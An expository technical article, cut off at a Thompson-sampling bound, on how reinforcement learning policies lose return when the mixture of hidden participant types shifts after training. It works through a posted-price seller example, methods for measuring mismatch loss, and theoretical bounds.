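# How deep reinforcement learning policies lose performance when the mix of private types changes after training

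## Private types, mixtures and the loss to be explained

Software that sets prices, tutors students or plays on a team with people has to act without knowing what the buyer would pay, what the student already understands or how the teammate likes to play. Its developers train it on a population, often a simulated one, that contains each kind of participant in some proportion. After release those proportions may change, and the software may then perform worse than it did in training. Some of that decline would affect any system, because the new population is harder to do well with, and the rest comes from having trained the software on a different mix.

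A small pricing problem can separate the two. A seller offers each buyer one unit of a good that costs the seller nothing. Low buyers value it at 1 and high buyers at 2. The seller posts a price without knowing the buyer's type, and the buyer takes the good if the price is no higher than its value to them. Only the prices 1 and 2 are worth considering, since any price in between sells only to high buyers, as 2 does, and brings in less.

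### Policies, returns and memory

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has observed so far. In the standard picture, set out in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent keeps an internal state, the policy turns that state into an action, the environment sends back an observation, and the agent updates its state and acts again. The aim is to maximise the policy's return, which is the expected sum of rewards over one episode. For the seller, an episode covers one buyer, and the reward is the price if the buyer accepts and zero otherwise.

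In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, which training adjusts by trial and error. *A rewarding line of work*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the network makes moves and positive or negative numbers reinforce or penalise them. A network in the seller's position would begin by posting both prices more or less at random. Price 1 brings in 1 every time, while price 2 brings in 2 on some visits and nothing on others. If 40% of buyers are low, price 2 averages 1.2, and the updates push the network towards posting 2 almost every time. The training process doesn't label buyers as high or low, so the network learns only from the average revenue, which depends on the mix of buyers it meets.

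When the same participant stays for several steps, earlier steps carry information about later ones, and a policy needs memory to use it. Recurrent memory is a set of numbers that the network updates after each observation and feeds back to itself at the next step. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) describe it as a summary of the interaction so far that supplies information missing from the current observation. They also found that recurrent networks frozen at their random initial values performed about as well as trained ones on most of their tasks, provided the layers reading the memory could learn. Anything a policy with a frozen recurrent network learns about its training population must therefore be stored outside the memory's update rule.

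### Types and the lottery that draws them

The word "type" for the hidden fact comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to avoid an infinite regress. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, each must guess the other's costs, then guess what the other guesses about its own, and so on. Harsanyi solved this by starting the game with a lottery that draws each player's attributes (costs, financial resources, information about the rival). Each player sees only their own attributes, but everybody knows the probabilities used in the draw. He wrote that one can equally well imagine the players coming from hypothetical populations "containing a mixture of individuals of different 'types'".

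A type is a fact about a participant that affects rewards or behaviour and that the policy cannot observe directly. A mixture, called a prior in Bayesian work, gives the probability of each type. Its support is the set of types with positive probability. Our seller trains under a training mixture of 40% low and 60% high, and later meets a test mixture of 70% low and 30% high, which has the same support.

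Reinforcement learning has its own version of the initial random draw of types. Researchers set up a family of environments with the same states and actions, draw one at the start of each episode, hold it fixed, and never tell the agent which one it got. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the two constructions term by term. The type is the task parameter drawn at reset, the mixture is the sampler that draws it, and the payoff a player expects before the draw is the average return over tasks. With a single decision-maker, the two constructions are the same by definition, so the seller can treat "sell to a low buyer" and "sell to a high buyer" as two tasks. With several decision-makers, the match is incomplete because a player may want to conceal a type, which has no equivalent in a family of tasks.

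The construction also extends to games with many steps. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) let private types affect each agent's reward while a shared state changes over time. Their experiments include lane-changing and congestion games.

If we treat types as tasks, we can use results about agents trained across many tasks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained agents with memory on prediction problems and on bandits, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. The agents learned to behave like Bayes-optimal agents for the training distribution, and their computational structure was similar too. A Bayes-optimal agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each type it may be facing. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule as observations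 arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected return given the belief and what it may still learn. Its belief before any observation is the training mixture. So a seller trained with 40% low buyers acts as if each new buyer were low with probability 0.4, whether or not anyone specified that number.

Observation corrects this starting belief slowly. The odds of low against high were 2 to 3 in training and are 7 to 3 in the test population, which is 3.5 times as high. Each new piece of evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number, so the seller's odds remain too low by a factor of 3.5 however much evidence arrives. This error is negligible when the evidence favours "low" by a thousand to one, but it can change the decision when the evidence is weak.

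Harsanyi's theory assumes that everyone knows the mixture, so the problem does not arise. In a footnote, he did distinguish subjective probabilities, which a player's choices reveal, from objective probabilities, which are defined by long-run frequencies, and remarked that it is often convenient to treat subjective probabilities as estimates of objective ones. A trained policy's estimate is off when its buyers come from a new population, because its belief reflects the type frequencies in the population it was trained on. Tao and Xu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, start from the observation that the type distribution is rarely common knowledge in practice.

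### Splitting the drop

The network learns to post a price of 2 under the training mixture and earns 1.2 per buyer. When the share of low types rises to 70%, the network still posts 2 because it isn't retrained, and it earns only 0.6 per buyer.

| Share of low types | Price 1 earns | Price 2 earns | Best return with types hidden | Best return with types visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (training) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
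| 70% (test) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 |

The raw drop is a policy's return under the training mixture minus the same policy's return under the test mixture, which here is 0.6. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this difference the generalisation gap. The raw drop overstates the seller's error because the best attainable revenue also fell, from 1.2 to 1, so even a seller who knew the new proportions exactly would have lost 0.2. The other 0.4 is the mismatch loss, which is the best return under the test mixture for any policy that, like the deployed one, cannot see types, minus the deployed policy's return under that mixture.

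In that definition, the words "also cannot see types" exclude from the loss any revenue that a seller could earn only by seeing valuations. A seller who could see them would charge every buyer their full valuation and earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. The deployed policy earns 0.7 less than that, but 0.3 of the shortfall arises because types are hidden, and a better estimate of the mixture would not recover it. *VariBAD* (2019) gives the general rule that a policy which has to infer its task can do no better than the best policy that already knows the task.

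Tao and Xu similarly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a rival's type is irreducible, since a player who knew the true distribution would still not know which type was drawn, but uncertainty about the distribution shrinks as players observe more draws. In their model, players see everyone's types at the end of each round. A seller who posts prices has less informative data. At price 1, for example, everybody buys, so the sales record is the same under every mixture.

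If the shift runs the other way, revenue can stay the same even though the seller has a mismatch loss. A seller trained on 70% low types learns to post 1. In the population with 40% low types it still earns 1 per buyer, so the raw drop is zero, but a seller who knew the new mixture would earn 1.2. The mismatch loss is 0.2 per buyer. If the share of low types instead rises from 40% to 45%, price 2 earns 1.1 instead of 1.2, but it is still the better price, so the whole raw drop is unavoidable.

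The two prices earn the same at 50% low types. A seller who chose the best price in training has a mismatch loss only if the training and test mixtures fall on opposite sides of that point. For the seller who posts 2, the loss is 0.02 at 51% low types and rises by 0.02 with each further percentage point.

One more entry belongs in the accounts when training itself fell short of the best policy:

raw drop = fall in the best attainable return + mismatch loss − shortfall in training

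A network that had learned to post a price of 1.9 would earn 1.14 in training and 0.57 afterwards. Its raw drop of 0.57 is smaller than that of the seller who posts 2, but its mismatch loss of 0.43 is larger, so ranking policies by raw drop would favour the worse seller. Mismatch loss, as defined, therefore includes both ordinary training error and the effect of the mixture, and estimating the two separately takes some care.

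### Changes that are not reweighting

In everything so far the buyers stayed the same and only their proportions moved. That is reweighting: a change in the probabilities of types that were all present in training. For a fixed policy π and a mixture p, the return is a weighted average,

$$J(\pi, p) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, J(\pi, \theta),$$

where J(π, θ) is the per-type return, the policy's return when it faces type θ. Reweighting alters the weights p(θ) and leaves every per-type return alone. Price 2 earns 0 from a low buyer and 2 from a high one, before the shift and after it.

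Other changes can look much the same to the seller. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five parts of an interaction that may differ between training and deployment: the distribution of starting states, what the agent observes, how its hardware and software carry out the policy, how the environment moves from state to state, and how it assigns rewards. If the type is treated as part of the hidden starting state, reweighting changes the distribution of starting states. If the type is left out, reweighting looks like a change of rules, because the chance of a sale at price 2 has gone from 0.6 to 0.3 for no visible reason. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying the source of an unknown change from the interaction data. They also found, in published benchmarks and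 their own small gridworld experiments, that the ranking of methods varied with the part that changed, so good results under one kind of change do not establish robustness to another.

A buyer who values the good at 0.5 would be a new type, outside the support of the training mixture. Reweighting the training data cannot prepare the seller for such a buyer, since no training episode contained one. A rare type can also be missing from the training data even though it belongs to the support. A type with probability 0.001 has more than a one in three chance of never appearing in a run of 1,000 episodes, in which case the network has no more experience with it than with a new type.

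A change in the rules is also distinct from a change in the mixture. If a marketplace starts charging the seller 0.5 for every sale, the same price to the same buyer brings a different reward, so the per-type returns change even though the mixture doesn't.

Participants may also change what they do. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an incumbent firm must fight or accommodate a newcomer without seeing whether it is strong or weak. While both types enter the market, fighting is the better choice only if fewer than a third of newcomers are strong. If reweighting lowers the strong share below a third, the incumbent begins to fight. A weak newcomer would then lose 2 by entering and get 0 by staying out, so it stays out. The incumbent no longer meets weak newcomers, even though the mix of potential entrants has not changed since the fighting began. Such responses are common in auctions and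 contracts, and an analysis of reweighting alone does not cover them.

### When a change of mixture costs nothing

If one action is best against every type, it is best against every mixture of them, so the mismatch loss is zero however the mixture changes. For example, if a law capped the price at 1, that would be the most the seller could charge either type of buyer, and the seller could ignore their proportions.

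The loss can also vanish when the seller can learn the buyer's type early and at little cost. Suppose each buyer visits three times, wanting a new unit each time, and the seller remembers earlier visits. The seller posts 2 on the first visit. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 2; if the buyer refuses, the seller knows the type is low and charges 1 on the two remaining visits. A high buyer pays 6 in total and a low buyer pays 2. The seller therefore earns an average of 4.4 per buyer under the training mixture and 3.2 under the test mixture, while posting 1 throughout earns 3 under both. Posting 2 on the first visit is the best policy under both mixtures, so the mismatch loss is zero, although the raw drop is 1.2.

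With fewer visits, the testing policy has less time to make up for the refused sale. Over two visits it earns 1.9 from the population with 70% low types, where price 1 earns 2, so the mismatch loss is 0.1. With a single visit, it has no chance to lower its price after a refusal, and the loss is again 0.4. More visits help, but the number needed depends on the test mixture. Above 75% low types, the testing policy earns less than price 1 even over three visits.

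The calculations assume that buyers accept any price up to their value. A high buyer who worked out the pricing scheme could refuse once and then buy twice at 1, for a total gain of 2, whereas accepting price 2 three times gains nothing.

When nobody has a reason to conceal the hidden fact, a policy that checks it first can be robust to a change in the mixture. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, compared policies on a small map where a hidden mode determines which of two goals gives a reward. When a 90-to-10 mixture of modes was reversed, a policy that first used a step to find out the mode remained stable, while one that ignored the mode and headed for the usual goal degraded sharply.

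## How the loss is measured

The posted-price seller's mismatch loss took a few lines of arithmetic to calculate, because the best price for each mixture was easy to find. Researchers usually apply deep reinforcement learning to tasks whose best policy is unknown, so they have to estimate the loss by experiment. They first fix the policy by switching off training. If the policy kept learning after the shift, the result would depend on how fast it learned as well as on the old training mixture. A fixed policy may still update its memory within an episode, since that is part of how it acts.

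### Returns type by type

The experimenter runs the fixed policy for many episodes against each type and averages its returns for each type separately. Changing the mixture doesn't change the policy's expected return against each type, so its return under any mixture of the same types can be estimated by weighting these averages by each type's share. The experimenter then trains a second policy on the test mixture, using the same algorithm and amount of training, and measures its return the same way.

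Take an agent that plays a team game with partners who are either skilled or novices, and that cannot see which kind it has. Skilled partners make up 90% of the training mixture and 10% of the test mixture. The per-type scores here are invented:

| | With a skilled partner | With a novice | Training mixture | Test mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 90 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
| Policy retrained on the test mixture | 70 | 18 | 64.8 | 23.2 |
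| Best possible if the type were known | 100 | 20 | 92 | 28 |

The original policy's score drops by 64 points when the mix of types changes. Even a perfect player who knew every partner's type would drop by 64 points, from 92 to 28, because novices are harder to score with. Retraining recovers only 5.2 points.

Those 5.2 points are a lower bound on the mismatch loss, because the best policy for the test mixture does at least as well as the retrained one. The bottom row supplies an upper bound. A policy that cannot see types never beats the best one that can, so the loss is at most 28 − 18 = 10, which is the original policy's average per-type regret under the test mixture. For a policy π_p trained on mixture p and a policy π_q retrained on mixture q,

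$$J(\pi_q,q)-J(\pi_p,q)\;\le\;\text{mismatch loss}\;\le\;\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,\bigl[J^*(\theta)-J(\pi_p,\theta)\bigr],$$

where J*(θ) is the best return possible against a known type θ. The two bounds use two different reference policies. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) calls the first kind a population policy, which maximises a weighted average of values across people, and contrasts it with policies fitted to a subgroup or an individual.

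The lower bound also comes close to isolating the effect of the mixture. Mismatch loss includes ordinary training error, but both policies had the same training budget. If their performance falls short of what that training could have achieved by similar amounts, the shortfalls largely cancel when one policy's performance is subtracted from the other's. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025) splits the effect further in a simulated classroom. The tutor's policy and its model of the student population are separate components, so the experimenters could mismatch one at a time.

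### Average, worst type and regret

The average return an operator earns from a population depends on the mixture. In the example, the original policy has the higher average whenever more than about 29% of partners are skilled. An average can also hide a policy's poor performance for one group. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, compared rules for when an AI health coach should use tools such as web search. Always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one. But it did worse on both the objective part of the reward and satisfaction for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The overall ranking also depended on the reward weights. Without them, the always-tool rule scored lower on the objective part, 0.229 against 0.328. The pilot had only seven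 users, too few to establish which rule is better.

The return against the worst type can be measured without guessing the test mixture. The retrained policy does better on this measure, 18 to 10. However, the worst type is often the hardest one. The retrained policy's return with skilled partners could fall from 70 to 18 without changing its worst-type return.

Per-type regret corrects for difficulty by subtracting each return from the best possible return with that type. The original policy's largest regret is 10 and the retrained policy's is 30, so the ranking reverses in favor of the original policy. Dividing each return by the best possible return reverses the ranking again, because the original policy gets only half of what is possible with novices, while the retrained policy gets at least 70% with every type. Some regret is unavoidable when types are hidden, so a large value does not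 prove that better training would help.

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a measure close to regret for agents that must work with unfamiliar partners without further training. They scored each agent by how close it came to an approximate best response to each partner, because they objected that average return ignores differences in the partners' own ability. They also found that automatically generated test partners cluster in a few styles, which favours agents that happen to suit the common ones. They therefore selected partners whose best responses differ, since two partners can behave differently and still require the same response. This spreads the test partners more evenly, but an even spread matches deployment only if the deployed population is also even.

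### Reweighting logged episodes

When the experimenter has only a log of past episodes, importance weighting can estimate performance under the test mixture if the log records each partner's type. Each episode gets a weight equal to its partner type's probability in the test mixture divided by that type's probability in training. In the team game, the weight is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for a skilled partner and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a novice. A log of 900 episodes with skilled partners and 100 with novices then counts as 100 skilled and 900 novice episodes.

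The estimate now rests mostly on 100 episodes. A common measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times\frac{1}{81}+100\times 81}\approx 123.$$

The 1,000 logged episodes carry about as much information as 123 episodes drawn directly from the test population.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) showed that this formula rests on several rough approximations. It uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged. It therefore gives 123 for this log whether returns with novices hardly vary, so that 100 episodes are plenty, or vary widely, so that the log is less informative than 123 episodes. The survey-statistics version, implemented in the software package *balance* (2023), assumes that weights and outcomes are uncorrelated, which is doubtful when the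 types matter because their returns differ. The formula fails completely if the log contains 1,000 skilled partners and no novices. All the weights are then equal and it gives 1,000, although the log holds no information about 90% of the test population.

In a simulator, the experimenter can avoid most of this loss of effective sample size by choosing each episode's type. With 500 episodes of each type, the effective sample size is about 610 for the test mixture and at least 500 for any mixture of the two types.

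Weighting also assumes that participants of a given type behave as they did before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires this, and also requires that the data being weighted include every kind of participant in the new population. In its example, a model uses data on users' activity. Weighting by other user attributes accounts for a change in the mix of users, but misses a change in activity among otherwise similar users.

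A log of the original policy's games does not directly give the retrained policy's return, because the retrained policy would have acted differently. The experimenter has to add a second set of weights: for each logged action, the retrained policy's probability of taking it divided by the original policy's. An episode's weight is the product of these ratios. If the retrained policy is 1.5 times as likely to take the logged action at each of ten steps, the episode's weight is about 58. Ozolcer and Bae capped their ratios at 50 and evaluated single turns, and they did not claim to estimate the value of whole conversations.

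### When nobody recorded the types

An experimenter who can sample from the new population can estimate the mismatch loss without type labels. The experimenter trains a second policy on that population, runs both policies there on fresh episodes, and compares their average returns. Without labels, however, the experimenter cannot break the results down by type, and so cannot predict the return under a third mixture.

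When only old logs are available, the types have to be inferred from participants' behaviour. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) estimates each student's proficiency from the full record of their interactions with a tutoring system, and reweights the records to match a common reference distribution. This is harder because the estimation method pulls students with short records towards the middle of the scale, and because later rounds contain only the students who stayed, who may be more able or more motivated. As a result, the distribution of estimated proficiency changes from round to round even if no student's ability does.

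Classification errors distort the estimate most when a type is rare. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of each type correctly in the log of 900 skilled partners and 100 novices. It labels 260 partners as novices, but only 80 of them are. If this group gets 90% of the weight, real novices get only about 28%, so the estimate still describes mostly skilled partners.

If the labelling error rates are known, the experimenter can correct for them. The average return in each labelled group is a weighted average of the two per-type returns, with known weights, so the two groups give two equations in two unknowns. The correction assumes that labelling errors do not depend on how the episode went, an assumption that a classifier can easily violate if it reads the record of the episode.

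### What published protocols vary

The simulated classroom is one of the few published protocols that change only the proportions of hidden types. Most others introduce a different kind of change, so their results are weaker evidence about reweighting than their descriptions of "distribution shift" suggest.

Wibowo and colleagues tested their taxonomy on a 30-by-30 grid where an agent has to reach a target. They compared three standard algorithms: DQN, which learns the value of each action from stored experience, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly from recent experience. After 250 episodes they changed one of the five components, and training continued for another 150. They summarised each response in a shift adaptation score,

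$$S=\frac{\sqrt{B\,E}}{1+t\,(1-r)(1-E)}.$$

Here E is the success rate at the end, and B combines the average success rates before and after the shift. t is the fraction of the post-shift period that the agent needed to recover to a target level, and r is the rise from the lowest point to the end. When obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.837, A2C 0.446 and PPO 0.386. When the agent's starting position moved from the bottom of the grid to the right side, A2C scored 0.716, PPO 0.569 and DQN 0.449. Several of the differences between algorithms were small compared with the variation across five runs.

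None of these changes reweights hidden types. Even the change of starting position introduces new starts instead of altering the frequency of old ones. Good performance before the shift also raises the score. When the agent's field of view was displaced, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.440, yet its blended score was 0.644. Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact separately, which is closer to the loss of a fixed policy. But they computed it from a success rate averaged over the last 50 episodes, which a single new episode can change by at most 0.02. The largest immediate drop they report is 0.02, the largest this measure could show.

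Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied weights to the scores of training methods. They trained a separate traffic-signal controller for each of 164 intersections in Salt Lake City and weighted the resulting delays by how common each intersection was. IPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, had a normalised delay of 0.84 on the single intersection used in earlier work and 1.7 across the whole set, which was worse than an untuned fixed timetable. Two conventional controllers beat all four learned ones. Every controller was tested on the intersection where it was trained, so no policy faced a hidden type or an unfamiliar mixture. The study shows that the choice of test mixture can strongly affect how methods rank.

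Jayawardana and colleagues also changed the weights and tested how well a subset of intersections represented the full set. When the intersections on which controllers failed were rare, a random subset drawn without replacement often overestimated performance unless it included nearly all the intersections. An evaluation with hidden types carries the same risk if it samples a few types from a long list.

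Tests with held-out populations change which types of co-player an agent can meet. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained groups of agents in 21 games and then tested them in about 85 scenarios with the same rules but unfamiliar co-players. The tested agents were the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. In two of the games, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward performed as well as selfish agents in training but closer to random play in the tests, because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors exploited them.

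Melting Pot's universalization test comes closer to reweighting. Every player is a copy of one agent from the trained group, so a policy that was present in training now has a 100% share. In a game about chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well in training but badly in this test, because some had specialised in one role and relied on others to fill the rest. The test still changes more than the mix, because an agent meets copies of itself, which it never did in training.

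*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applies the held-out design to language-model agents. Contestants built agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on hidden ones. The agents struggled most where they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The hidden scenarios could differ in both setting and co-players, so the ranking does not separate the effects of the two. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with a sequence of partners, from those trained with the same random seed to those produced by other methods, learned imitations of people, and real people. This measures how an agent copes with less familiar partners, but not how it would cope with familiar ones in new proportions.

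### Seeds, selected runs and weak references

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different policies, and the difference may not show in their training scores. Suppose novices make up 10% of the training mixture and 90% of the test mixture. If two runs differ by 10 points with novices and are otherwise equal, their returns differ by 1 point under the training mixture and by 9 under the test mixture. Both the original and the retrained policy therefore need several seeds. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once per game, so a gap between two algorithms in a single game could be due to the seed.

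In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2023) recommend using ten random seeds and a control group of identical agents that continue without the shift. Subtracting the control group's returns removes changes that would have happened anyway. Their tests used altered images and replacement teammates. In a simulated power grid run by five agents, replacing one or two with agents trained in another group had little effect, while replacing three cut performance sharply. A single untrained replacement did more harm than three trained ones.

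Picking the best of several training runs can make performance appear to drop when it hasn't. If ten runs yield equally good policies and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average. When that policy is evaluated again on the test mixture, its score will therefore fall by about 3 points on average, even if the shift has no effect. Choosing the run on one set of episodes and measuring it on another, under both mixtures, avoids this problem. The original and retrained policies should also be selected by the same rule, since comparing the best of ten retrained runs with an average original run inflates the loss. Leaving out failed runs has a similar effect. Jayawardana and colleagues did this in some of their training curves, which show only the successful runs wherever at least one succeeded.

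Weak reference policies usually make the measured loss too small. To get a rough upper limit on performance, Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on each test scenario. Some exploiters did worse than ordinary agents, either because their opponents were too strong to learn against from scratch or because they were too selfish for a game that required cooperation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios, and a later contest scored its entries against the range of that version's baselines. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 in that contest means an agent beat the best baseline. Such an agent would have negative regret against that baseline. The best responses in *ZSC-Eval* are also trained, so they may fall short of the true optimum.

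An experimenter can tighten the estimate of the loss by comparing the original policy with the best policy that any method has found for the test mixture or, in a small problem, with the exact optimum. If the original policy beats the retrained one on the test mixture by more than sampling error, the retraining has failed and the experiment cannot measure the mismatch loss.

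## What can be proved about a policy trained on the wrong mixture

Estimating the mismatch loss by experiment requires retraining for each test mixture, but some facts about the loss can be proved for any policy without an experiment. Like reweighting, the proofs require that the distribution of the hidden variable changes while the observations and rewards that go with each of its values do not. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (2025) states this assumption for a related problem. Participants may still respond to the policy during an episode, as long as they follow the same rule as in training.

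### Straight lines and the curve above them

Let x be the share of low buyers. Price 1 earns 1 whatever x is, and price 2 earns 2(1 − x). Plotted against x, the return from price 1 is a horizontal line, and the return from price 2 is a straight line that falls from 2 to 0. Any fixed policy gives a straight line, because its return is a weighted average of its returns on each type and x changes only the weights. With three or more types, the line becomes a flat surface.

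The best attainable return at each x is the height of the highest line there. For the seller, this is 2(1 − x) up to x = 0.5 and 1 from there on. This curve is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never rises above the straight line joining them. For example, the best returns at 40% and 70% low buyers are 1.2 and 1, which average 1.1. If we merge two such populations of equal size, 55% of buyers are low and the best return is only 1. A seller who knew which population each buyer came from could still earn 1.1, but the merger removes that information.

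Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, pointed out that the curve consists of finitely many straight pieces when the number of deterministic policies is finite. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task in which actions change a state and bring rewards.) Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the line of a policy optimal for the training mixture touches the curve at that mixture and lies on or below it everywhere else. The gap between the curve and the line is the mismatch loss, which they call Bayes-optimal regret.

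The mismatch loss is a convex curve minus a straight line, so it is convex too. If the policy was optimal in training, the loss is zero at the training mixture, and doubling a shift in the same direction at least doubles the loss. The seller who posts 2 loses nothing at 40% low buyers, 0.2 per buyer at 60%, and 0.6 at 80%. Convexity also limits the loss between two mixtures. The same seller loses 1 per buyer at 100% low buyers, so the loss at 70%, halfway between 40% and 100%, can be at most 0.5, and it is actually 0.4. Upper bounds on the loss at two mixtures therefore give an upper bound at every mixture between them, with no further training.

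### Bounds from the distance between mixtures

The total variation distance d between two mixtures is the share of the population that would have to switch type to turn one into the other. For the seller,

$$d=\tfrac12\bigl(|0.4-0.7|+|0.6-0.3|\bigr)=0.3,$$

so it is as if three buyers in ten had switched from high to low. Each switch costs the policy at most the difference between its highest and lowest per-type returns. For a policy π, a training mixture p and a test mixture q, this gives

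$$J(\pi,p)-J(\pi,q)=\sum_\theta\,[p(\theta)-q(\theta)]\,J(\pi,\theta)\;\le\; d\,\Bigl[\max_\theta J(\pi,\theta)-\min_\theta J(\pi,\theta)\Bigr].$$

A price of 2 earns 2 from a high buyer and 0 from a low one, a spread of 2. The bound is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which equals the seller's raw drop. With more types the bound is usually loose, because it covers the case where everyone who switches goes from the most profitable type to the least profitable.

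A similar argument bounds the mismatch loss. Let D(θ) be the advantage, against type θ, of the best policy for the test mixture over the deployed policy. The mismatch loss is the average of D under the test mixture. Under the training mixture the average of D cannot be positive, because the deployed policy is the best one there. The loss is therefore no larger than the change in the average of D between the two mixtures:

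$$\text{mismatch loss}=\sum_\theta q(\theta)D(\theta)\;\le\;\sum_\theta\,[q(\theta)-p(\theta)]\,D(\theta)\;\le\; d\,\Bigl[\max_\theta D(\theta)-\min_\theta D(\theta)\Bigr].$$

Price 1 has an advantage of 1 over price 2 with low buyers and of −1 with high buyers. The spread is again 2 and the bound is again 0.6, but the true loss is 0.4. The bound exceeds the loss by 0.2 because price 1 was worse than price 2 by that amount in training. A cruder bound doesn't require knowing the best policy for the test mixture. If the per-type returns of all policies lie in a range of width S, the spread of D is at most 2S and the loss is at most 2Sd, which is 1.2 for the seller.

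Other measures of distance can give tighter limits. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) trains agents to query an unknown system until they can recommend a good option, then freezes them and changes the distribution of systems. The probability of success lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by at most d. If no type becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of C. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of training episodes. If d is 0.3 and no type more than doubles its share, the first bound allows a failure rate of 31% and the second only 2%. If instead a single type grows from 0.1% to 1% of the population, d is 0.009 and C is 10, so the bounds are 1.9% and 10%.

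The same work derives a bound from the chi-squared distance, which weights each change by how rare the type was in training:

$$|J(\pi,q)-J(\pi,p)|\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p\,J(\pi,\theta)},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_\theta\frac{(q(\theta)-p(\theta))^2}{p(\theta)}.$$

For the seller, χ² is 0.375 and the variance of the per-type returns in training is 0.96, so the bound is √0.36 = 0.6, which is again exact. The effective sample size of a reweighted log is roughly the number of episodes divided by 1 + χ². In the log of 900 skilled partners and 100 novices, 1 + χ² is about 8.1, so the 1,000 episodes had an effective sample size of only 123. A type absent from training makes both C and χ² infinite. The total variation bound still holds, but it requires a limit on how badly the policy can do against that type.

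Average performance in training also puts a lower bound on how much of the training population a policy handles well. A policy that succeeds in 99% of training episodes must succeed at least 90% of the time against types that make up at least 90% of the training mixture, since otherwise its failures would add up to more than 1%. This argument guarantees no success against the remaining types, so if they grow to half of the population, the guaranteed overall success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%.

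### A wrong starting belief

For a policy with memory, part of the loss comes from misjudging the type of participant it faces. The policy applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from the proportions in the training mixture, which are wrong for the test mixture. Suppose a type made up 10% of the training mixture, and the policy observes something three times as likely from this type as from any other. The odds against the type fall from 9:1 to 9:3, so the policy assigns it a probability of 25%. If the type makes up 90% of the test mixture, the same observation raises the odds in its favour from 9:1 to 27:1, and the correct probability is about 96%.

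The trained policy's odds on this type are too low by a factor of 81. Each observation triples the odds, so the policy needs four more to reach the belief that an agent with the right mixture already holds. Suppose the policy should treat the participant as this type whenever the type is more likely than not. The informed agent does so from the start, but the trained policy does so only after the third observation, because its odds are exactly even after two. This delay matters little in an episode of a hundred steps, but an episode of three steps ends before the policy can change its behavior.

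Even a small change of mixture can produce a large error in belief. For example, suppose a type's share rises from 0.1% to 1%, and everyone of this type gives a certain signal but only one in a thousand of the others does. After the signal, the trained policy assigns the type a probability of 50%, while the correct probability is 91%. This error is rare, however, because the signal occurs in only about 1.1% of episodes. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) proved a general limit on the average error. Averaged over the histories that arise under the true mixture, the total variation distance between the wrong and the right belief is at most twice the distance between the two mixtures. In the example, the average is 0.0045 and the limit is 0.018.

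### How the loss grows with the horizon

Simchowitz and colleagues used this result to bound the total reward that a Bayesian algorithm can lose. In their main setting, a bandit, a lottery draws an average reward for each action, and the agent then chooses actions for H steps. One common algorithm, Thompson sampling, draws one possible set of average rewards from its belief at each step and takes the action that is best in that set. Suppose that the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B. Then Thompson sampling started from the wrong mixture and Thompson sampling started from the right one differ in expected total reward by at most

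$$2H^2 d\,B.$$

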